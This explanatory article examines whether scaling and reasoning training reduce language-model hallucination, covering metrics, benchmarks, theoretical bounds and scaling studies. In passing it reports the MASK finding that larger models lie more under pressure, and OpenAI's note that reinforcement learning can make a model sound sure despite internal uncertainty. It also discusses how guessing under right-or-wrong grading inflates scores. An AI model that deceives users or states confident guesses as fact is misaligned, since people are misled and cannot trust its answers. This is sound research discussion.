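# Whether scaling and reasoning training reduce AI hallucination without dedicated honesty research

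## What counts as a hallucination, and how is it measured?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

Language models have improved quickly at most other things, but people disagree about whether hallucination will decline too. Some think reliability is a by-product of capability, because a model with more knowledge and better reasoning makes fewer errors. Others think a model has to learn separately to indicate when it lacks an answer, which requires deliberate work.

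Both views are claims about training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Scaling means increasing the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned), the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning in which the model writes out intermediate steps and is rewarded for a correct final answer. If reliability is a by-product, scaling and reasoning training should produce it.

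The stated aim of targeted honesty training is instead for the model to abstain or voice doubt when it does not know. For example, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing document OpenAI published with the model, describes how the company gave one GPT-5 model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this.

### Error, unsupported claim and dishonesty

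People use "hallucination" for at least three faults, and a model can have one without the others.

The dissertation titles were factual errors from memory. The chatbot was drawing on parametric knowledge, the facts a model can produce from its trained weights without documents or search. Graders check such answers against real-world facts.

In a grounded task, the answer must rest on supplied documents or search results, so an unsupported claim is a failure. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tests for this in legal work. A model reads case documents and drafts work such as memos and deposition summaries. A second model then lists any statements that contradict the documents, attribute content to them that they don't contain, or assert specifics about the case with no basis in the record. A third model re-examines each flag and can dismiss it. One material hallucination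 reduces the score for the whole task to zero. The check doesn't assess whether the draft gets the law right. Support is different from truth, since a model can state a true fact that isn't in the documents or faithfully repeat a document's mistake.

A model is dishonest when what it states conflicts with what it otherwise treats as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it. To find a model's "belief", they ask about a fact several times in neutral terms and check that the answers agree. Then they raise the same fact in a setting that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as drafting a press statement. They measure honesty by whether the statement matches the belief, and they measure accuracy separately, by whether the belief is true.

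Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60). Bigger models knew more and were, if anything, more willing to lie under pressure. Ren and colleagues also warn of "safetywashing", or presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A model's score on a truthfulness test can rise simply because it has learned more facts, even if it behaves the same way when it doesn't know the answer.

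That is a fair warning to anyone who holds the by-product view, but it does not refute the view. A model that invents a stranger's birthday probably has no stable belief about the date, and MASK does not count an answer as a lie when the model has no consistent belief. A model could therefore be perfectly honest by this measure and still hallucinate often. OpenAI also notes in the GPT-5 card that reinforcement learning can teach a model to sound sure even when its internal reasoning indicates uncertainty. Such an answer is arguably both an error and a deception, so the two categories can overlap.

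### How much a model knows, and what it does otherwise

Most of the numbers in the debate come from short questions with a single right answer. The model can get such a question right, get it wrong, or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know" for lack of knowledge. (Refusing on safety grounds is something else.) Four measures follow:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
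- Wrong-answer share is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly.
- Hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions that the model does not answer correctly. This is the definition of Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis.
- Net score is accuracy minus wrong-answer share. Abstaining costs nothing, and a wrong answer cancels a right one.

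The first three are tied together. Suppose a model faces *N* questions and gets *c* right and *i* wrong. Its accuracy is *c*/*N*, its wrong-answer share is *i*/*N*, and its hallucination rate is *i*/(*N* − *c*). Multiplying and dividing the wrong-answer share by (*N* − *c*) gives

*i*/*N* = (*N* − *c*)/*N* × *i*/(*N* − *c*)

or, in words,

**wrong-answer share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.**

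The first factor is the share of questions the model fails to answer correctly. The second is how often it gives a wrong answer to those questions instead of declining to answer.

In a hypothetical example, Model A answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 40%. Model B answers only 50% correctly, but it guesses wrongly on just 10% and abstains on the remaining 40%.

| | Model A | Model B |
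|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Abstention | 0% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 20% |
| Wrong-answer share | 40% × 100% = 40% | 50% × 20% = 10% |
| Net score | 20 | 40 |

A is more accurate than B, but it gives wrong answers four times as often. To match B's share of wrong answers through knowledge alone, A would have to reach 90% accuracy. It could also match B without learning any new facts, by abstaining on three quarters of the questions it cannot answer.

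If the hallucination rate stays constant, every gain in accuracy lowers the share of wrong answers, so the by-product view is arithmetically correct. Whether the rate does stay constant as models grow and learn to reason is an empirical question. Accuracy also has a limit because, as OpenAI points out, some questions can't be answered by any model. OpenAI adds that recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model. A model with no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model with some has to judge how reliable its Māori is.

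The split between accuracy and hallucination rate is imperfect. Lucky guesses raise accuracy, and abstaining on questions the model could have answered lowers it. Hallucination rate is measured on the questions a model did not answer correctly, so models with different accuracy are measured on different questions. A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score is also zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

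Net score penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version, which awards one point for a right answer, none for an abstention, and minus *p* for a wrong answer. Under that rule, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds *p*/(1 + *p*). Net score sets *p* at 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold seems too low for medical or legal advice, and setting *p* at 9 would raise it to 90%.

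All of this assumes that a model can usefully estimate how likely it is to be right. Calibration measures this ability by comparing a model's confidence with how often it is right. Wei and colleagues tested it by asking models to state a percentage confidence with each answer, and by asking the same question 100 times to see whether the most frequent answers were also the most likely to be correct.

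### One name for several quantities

OpenAI and Artificial Analysis both publish hallucination rates, but they define them differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses the term for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. Model A has a rate of 40% and Model B 10% by OpenAI's definition, compared with 100% and 20% by Artificial Analysis's. The gap widens as models become more accurate. A model that answers every question and gets 90% right would have a rate of 10% by OpenAI's definition and 100% by Artificial Analysis's. On one test, OpenAI's o4-mini had a rate of 75% by OpenAI's definition, which would be about 99% by Artificial Analysis's.

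OpenAI also uses the term inconsistently. The GPT-5 card uses "hallucination rate" for the percentage of factual claims in a response that contain an error, and a few paragraphs later for the share of short questions answered wrongly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "response-level hallucination rate", which counts a response as a failure if it contains any error. OpenAI measured this rate on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by earlier models, and cautions that the results do not represent rates in ordinary use.

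A model's hallucination rate can be very different when counted by response rather than by claim. If 2% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about a third of responses with twenty claims will contain at least one error.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell what a figure means. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra halved within hours and returned to its original value by the next day. OpenAI attributed such changes to noise and fixes. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card had "barely any details" about the internal test, not even the number of questions.

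### How three benchmarks work

SimpleQA, a test that Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Human trainers wrote each question to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second trainer answered independently, and the researchers kept a question only if the two agreed. To make the test difficult, they showed the writer four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and the writer had to start again unless at least one was wrong. A check on 1,000 questions suggested that about 3% have faults, such as ambiguity or reputable sources that disagree. If a model answered only two or three percent of the questions wrong, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the model or the test was at fault.

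In SimpleQA, a ChatGPT model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer that hedges by naming the right footballer and then tentatively adding a wrong one counts as incorrect. The questions are ones that a model had already answered wrongly, so SimpleQA scores are a poor guide to how often errors occur in everyday use. The test also covers only short answers, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) calls it an open question whether models that are factual in short answers are also factual in long ones.

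PersonQA is an OpenAI test about people, and much less is known about it. In the system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) describes the test in one sentence, as questions and publicly available facts about people that measure accuracy on attempted answers. OpenAI gives no question count, sample questions or grading rules, and it explains the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated. For o3, accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 92%. If both were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100%, so they are most likely shares of all questions, with abstentions making up the difference. PersonQA can show differences between OpenAI's own models, but outsiders cannot check the questions or the grading.

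AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. For example, it revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a 2020 Privy Council case. The models answer without search or documents, and are told that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

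A Google model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Partially correct", a grade SimpleQA does not have, is for answers at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 where the reference is 24.8. These answers count as neither correct nor wrong. If a model replies that it doesn't know but suggests a couple of names, the reply is graded as not attempted. Under SimpleQA's rules, a wrong name in that reply would probably make it incorrect, and so a hallucination.

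Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are all in English, with many sources from English-speaking countries, and that GPT-5 wrote them, which might favour models of its own family. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, for which it removed questions that had become too easy. This left 3,000 questions and lowered most models' net scores even though the models had not changed, so scores from before and after that date do not belong on one trend line. There is no sign that training on the published questions has inflated results, since net scores on the published and private questions were almost identical across 86 models.

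## Why does ordinary training produce confident falsehoods?

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2026) give the most developed answer in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026 after a September 2025 preprint. Vempala worked at Georgia Tech and the others at OpenAI. They argue that pretraining pushes a model towards errors even when its training text contains none, and that post-training leaves many of these errors in place because the usual benchmarks reward guessing.

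### Writing is harder than checking

The argument about pretraining compares generating text with a simpler task, deciding whether a given text is valid. Each plausible text a model might produce belongs either to a set *V* of valid texts, which includes "I don't know", or to a set *E* of errors. In the simpler task, a classifier must label each item in a test "valid" or "error". Half the items come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are picked at random from *E*.

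Any language model can do this job, since it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

**error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ**

Here the error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, which corresponds to the wrong-answer share, and δ measures miscalibration.

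The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a classifier can fail. It can accept an error, which happens only if the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The classifier can also reject valid texts because the model gives them too little probability. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid texts below the threshold can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, so the rest must be on errors.

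The |*V*|/|*E*| term is small when there are many more wrong answers than valid ones. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones (the correct date and "I don't know"), so the term is about half a percentage point. For a true-or-false question, the term is so large that the bound is useless, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

The theorem's main assumption is that the other correction, δ, is small. δ is the gap between the probability that the model assigns to texts above the threshold and the share of the training distribution made up of those texts. A small δ is only a weak form of calibration, since a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything.

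δ should be small after pretraining. The standard training objective penalizes a model for giving a low probability to text that occurs. If δ were not zero, scaling all the above-threshold probabilities by a common factor would reduce the penalty, so training would still have an easy improvement to make. OpenAI's preprint also reproduces a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

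A model can avoid the bound by being badly calibrated in this sense. One that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that recites a training document at random. But both predict text very badly, and pretraining optimizes for predicting text well. The theorem therefore shows that a model which predicts text well will make errors wherever valid and invalid texts are hard to tell apart, not that all language models must hallucinate.

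### One-off facts and recurring patterns

A model can learn to recognize "Greatings" as an error because correct spelling follows patterns that recur constantly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from a million others. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

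For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound. They assume that each question has a single right answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. They call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. If *s* is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples *N*, then with at least 99% probability

**error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ**

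where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Their example is a model for which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in pretraining. Such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any post-training. With a billion training examples and perfect calibration, the corrections take off about one percentage point, which leaves a minimum of 19%. With only a million examples the minimum would be below 8%, so the result is informative only for very large datasets.

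The number of facts seen only once in training is relevant to errors because it indicates how many facts the model has never seen. This inference uses Alan Turing's estimate that the share of observations that occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a large sample are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about a fifth of the next mentions will be of birthdays the sample lacks.

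The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this. The right answer to an unseen question doesn't affect what the model learns, so the proof can treat that answer as drawn at random after training. On average, the classifier then does no better than a coin toss on unseen facts and misclassifies half of them. Multiplying this share by the factor of 2 gives an error rate equal to the whole unseen share.

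The supplement also describes an algorithm that comes very close to this minimum. It stores every fact it has seen, even once. On a question it has not seen, it abstains at the same rate as the training data for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. This shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem: a calibrated model learns how often writers abstain, which has little to do with whether the model has the answer.

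The bound fits the familiar observation that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which training data repeat many times. Kalai and colleagues also cite an empirical follow-up by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between errors, singletons and calibration. The original 2024 version of the bound, by Kalai and Vempala, did not account for prompts or abstention. *Innovation* (2026) restates that version as an approximate equality, in which a calibrated model's error rate is roughly the probability of the facts it has not seen.

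Invented references to books and articles are a well-known kind of hallucination, but they fit this explanation less well, because publications usually appear many times, on CVs, in reference lists and on publishers' pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They give a clearer example from the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot determine whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

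The singleton bound is therefore only a minimum. A model's error rate can exceed it if the model forgets facts, represents them badly, or repeats falsehoods from its training data. This makes the theory hard to refute by finding a high error rate, since another cause could always explain the excess.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle fix much of this by teaching the model to abstain when it is unlikely to be right. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard way of scoring models discourages abstaining.

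Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability *c* of being right, answering earns *c* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering earns *c* − (1 − *c*)*L* points on average, which is above zero only when *c* exceeds *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). This is the threshold given earlier for Wei and colleagues' scoring rule.

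| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The same answer is worth giving only under the two lower penalties. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to *L* = 0, and net score to *L* = 1.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks used by four popular leaderboards and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". These nine include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs, which pass or fail a set of tests) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions). The exception is WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may score 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair reply with some hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

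The survey is small and covers leaderboards as of June 2025. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports the same pattern in four other benchmarks, but these date from 2019 to 2021 and are a poor guide to what developers compete on in 2026. Newer tests such as AA-Omniscience do penalize wrong answers. OpenAI argues that adding a few such tests will not change much while the main leaderboards still reward lucky guesses.

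The weakest link in the argument is between scoring and training. That guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading is certain, but it does not follow that developers train models to adopt it. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, which makes the effect plausible without measuring it. (Rewards during reasoning training are a more direct route, which a later section examines.)

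Accuracy can hide a large difference in behaviour. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, even though it made almost four times as many errors.

The researchers then told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its wrong-answer share rose to 76.7%. Right answers had increased by about six percentage points and wrong ones by 56, so only about one in eleven of its additional answers was right, which means its earlier abstentions had been mostly sensible.

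### Stating the scoring rule in the question

No single penalty for errors suits every use, because an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question states how the grader will treat errors and abstentions. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams. They want existing benchmarks to adopt these rubrics so that developers would not have to choose between a high score and a cautious model.

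They tested the idea in February 2026 on every SimpleQA question, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The table compares each model's ordinary results with its results after this consistency check, with no scoring rule in the question. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score.

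| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The check cut errors by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude, which already abstained on about a third of the questions. But it also reduced every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer would adopt it to improve net score but not if they cared only about accuracy.

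In the next round, each question included the rule. The researchers expressed each penalty as an equivalent credit for abstaining, such as 50% of a point for *L* = 1 or 75% for *L* = 3.

| Model | Accuracy when the rule is *L* = 0 | Net score when the rule is *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

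Now the more careful method did better on both measures for every model. Just stating the rule also helped. Without a consistency check, Grok's net score rose from 2 to 22 when it was told that abstaining would earn half a point.

The gain in accuracy at *L* = 0 is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from giving the model a second try. Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt asking the model to pick the better of its two answers. The result still shows that an open rubric lets a developer use one method when errors are penalized and another when they are not, which is the point of the proposal.

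Stating the rule did not make the models good judges of their own knowledge. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely specify how confident they want a model to be. The experiment changed the models' prompts rather than their training. It shows that a different scoring rule would favour a known way of reducing errors, but not whether developers would respond by building more cautious models.

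### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers make the stronger claim that no amount of training can eliminate hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any failure to match a "ground truth" function that assigns one correct output to every input. They use a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor invented to compare the sizes of infinite sets.

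We can list every model in some family, at every stage of its training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, and list every possible question in the same way. If we define the correct answer to question *i* as something different from what model *i* answers, every model is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to question *i* also differs from the answers of all the earlier models on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

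The proof is sound, but its "truth" is a function constructed to contradict the models, and facts such as birthdays are not constructed that way. The paper's more practical part concerns tasks that need too much computation. Listing every string of *n* characters from a two-letter alphabet takes exponentially more steps as *n* grows, and current language models run in polynomial time. Xu and colleagues observe that adding layers only gives a larger polynomial-time model, so scaling cannot remove this limit.

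Xu and colleagues accept that a model can still refuse any number of questions, and that one that never answers never hallucinates, although their definition, read literally, counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the ground truth is something else. Their main theorem also excludes models that use search engines, calculators or databases.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, repeat the diagonal argument and add one based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. But the paper's theorem assumes the model cannot abstain, since it must output either "stops" or "does not stop" each time.

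OpenAI's preprint gives a simple counterexample to these arguments. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions those cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be far less useful than a chatbot. The preprint also cites theoretical work which finds that, for broad classes of languages, models that go beyond their training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover all valid output. Hallucination is therefore avoidable, but avoiding it means giving up some breadth.

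*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be as close to zero as one likes, even though the model still fails on infinitely many inputs. This is possible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. For instance, infinitely many questions are longer than a million words, but almost nobody asks them. The diagonal argument therefore doesn't explain everyday errors. However, the proof assumes that the training data are good enough, and the singleton bound is about the facts that real training data lack.

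*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that people can recognize the same problem in different words. In one example, a patient needs a fixed total dose from two treatments in the shortest time. The solution is to use whichever treatment has the higher dose rate. But there are endless ways to describe the rates, including as programs that print their digits, and it can be very hard to tell whether two descriptions refer to the same number, as 1 and 0.999… do.

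They prove that if each problem has one fixed wording, some program can answer them all correctly. A program that accepts every equivalent wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. They can even write down questions on which a given program fails, although the length they guarantee is about that of the program itself plus up to 3,300 characters. For a large language model, that would be a question as long as all its stored weights. (They add that failures also occur on shorter questions.)

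The condition "always answers" is essential, because Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a program with a time limit can handle every wording of these problems if it may give up. Within the limit, it either gives a correct answer with a proof or says "I don't know", and with more time it can solve more of them. Their result is thus an argument for abstention. Ravikumar cautions against applying it too directly to chatbots, since current models do not reason as consistently as the theorem requires, and a confidence threshold differs from the theorem's formal "I don't know" function.

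### What scale can and cannot fix

If Kalai and colleagues are right, scaling should reduce several kinds of error. A more powerful model can represent patterns that a weaker one cannot, such as the grammar that trigram models failed to capture. It can also retain more of its training data, which brings its error rate closer to the minimum set by unseen facts. Reasoning helps with some errors too. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts letters by spelling words out.

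More training data will lower the minimum itself only if it repeats facts that used to be rare. A larger crawl of the web also brings in more obituaries and town meeting minutes, each with facts found nowhere else, so the share of facts that appear only once may fall slowly. Mohsin and colleagues make the related point that the number of training examples a model needs to learn facts with no pattern grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. No amount of data will reveal an unpublished birthday or let a model decrypt a message that is infeasible to break.

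The theory gives no reason to expect scale alone to change what a model does when it lacks an answer. Scale raises accuracy, so the model gets fewer questions wrong. But under right-or-wrong scoring, even a model that knew its exact chance of being right would get its highest expected score by guessing every time. With web search, guessing is still the best strategy whenever the search fails to find the answer.

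If this explanation is right, larger models trained for accuracy will give a smaller share of wrong answers overall, but their hallucination rate will stay high. A sustained fall in the hallucination rate among models trained only for accuracy would be evidence against the explanation.

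## Do larger models make fewer factual errors?

Larger models answer more factual questions correctly. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, credits Kandpal and colleagues (2023) with finding that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of percentage points. Within BLOOM, a family of open models, size accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98). Two studies from 2026, including Li's, test the pattern on many more models.

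### How well models remember references

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from education and climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. The instructions allowed no commentary, which left the models little room to abstain, and only one of the 912 replies was a refusal. The study therefore tests parametric knowledge rather than willingness to admit ignorance.

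SourceVerify, an automated service, compared each reference with public databases. The title and the identifier (such as a DOI) each carry 25% of the weight, the authors 20%, and the year and the venue 15% each. The service adds a detail's weight if it matches, subtracts it if the databases contradict it, and adds nothing if it cannot be confirmed. It then divides the total by the combined weight of the details the model gave. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and venue but the wrong year, and no identifier, scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.6. A language model then graded the reference's relevance to the topic as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the researchers multiplied this grade by the SourceVerify score to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

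Human reviewers who rated 288 of the references agreed with SourceVerify 94% of the time, and it never labeled a fabricated reference as real. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, but the agreement figures exclude Smith's ratings.

Sixteen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every word, and ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Size accounted for 79% of the variation in their average quality (R² = 0.794). It accounted for 71% (R² = 0.712) in a set of 28 that also included mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. The researchers counted all of them when measuring size.

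Meta's Llama models scored 0.08 at 1 billion parameters, 0.32 at 8 billion and 0.64 at 405 billion. Two versions with 70 billion parameters scored 0.61 and 0.45, and the newer one was worse. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion, scored 0.22, below the 8-billion Llama. Size therefore predicts scores well across a wide range but poorly between two models of similar size.

The smallest models mostly filled in templates. For example, eight of the nine political science references from the 1-billion-parameter Llama were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Larger models recalled less well-known work. The real papers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama named had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those from the 405-billion-parameter model.

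### What a tenfold increase buys

Smith and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts quality from a model's size and from how much has appeared in print on the topic:

**quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)**

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly literature. The researchers could not see the training data, so they used *S* as a proxy for how often the topic occurs in it. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

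The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores across models and topics. This is lower than the 79% above because predicting a model's score on each topic is harder than predicting its average. Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18%.

A tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.48 inside the brackets, which multiplies the odds, quality/(1 − quality), by about 4.4. A tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic multiplies the odds by only 1.6. How much quality improves depends on the starting point. The table applies the formula to climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and to school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32.

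| Parameters | Climate change | Rural dropout prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 40 billion | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 400 billion | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 4 trillion (extrapolated) | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The first tenfold increase adds about 0.3 on the common topic and only 0.08 on the rare one. By the last row, there is little room left to improve on the common topic, and most of the gain is on the rare one. An average over many topics can hide this, because a model can score well overall while still being unreliable on obscure topics.

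The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic, while the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the fitted data, which end at 405 billion parameters, so they only roughly indicate that learning rare facts through scale takes a very large increase in model size.

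Their explanation is that a model has to store more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts interfere with one another. In this explanation, repetition in the training data strengthens a fact's signal, and more parameters reduce the noise. They acknowledge that the data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The study is also correlational and covers only one kind of fact in one language.

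The theory of one-off facts also centers on how often a fact appears in the training data, and Li's results suggest that this matters more than the fame of the fact's subject. For obscure places and institutions, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right founding year 26% of the time, compared with 73% and 47% for prominent ones. Thousands of texts mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in details. The share of responses with two or three false facts fell from 53% among models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to 19% among large commercial models, but about 40% of the large models' responses still contained one false fact.

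A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version, but failures to recall stored facts made up a growing share of errors as the models got larger.

### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

Li uses this relationship in reverse, estimating a model's size, which many companies keep secret, from the facts it has stored. A model can't deduce the year a small museum opened from general principles, so it has to store it. If about 500 years are plausible, storing the right one takes about nine bits, and earlier research put a model's capacity at two to four bits per parameter. A model that stores more such facts must therefore have more parameters.

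The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Li set the tiers using six models, ordered from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question belongs to the fourth tier if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly. Many of the hardest questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one related paper, system, institution or co-author, so that a plausible guess at the field doesn't earn full marks.

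Across 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters (R² = 0.910). When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

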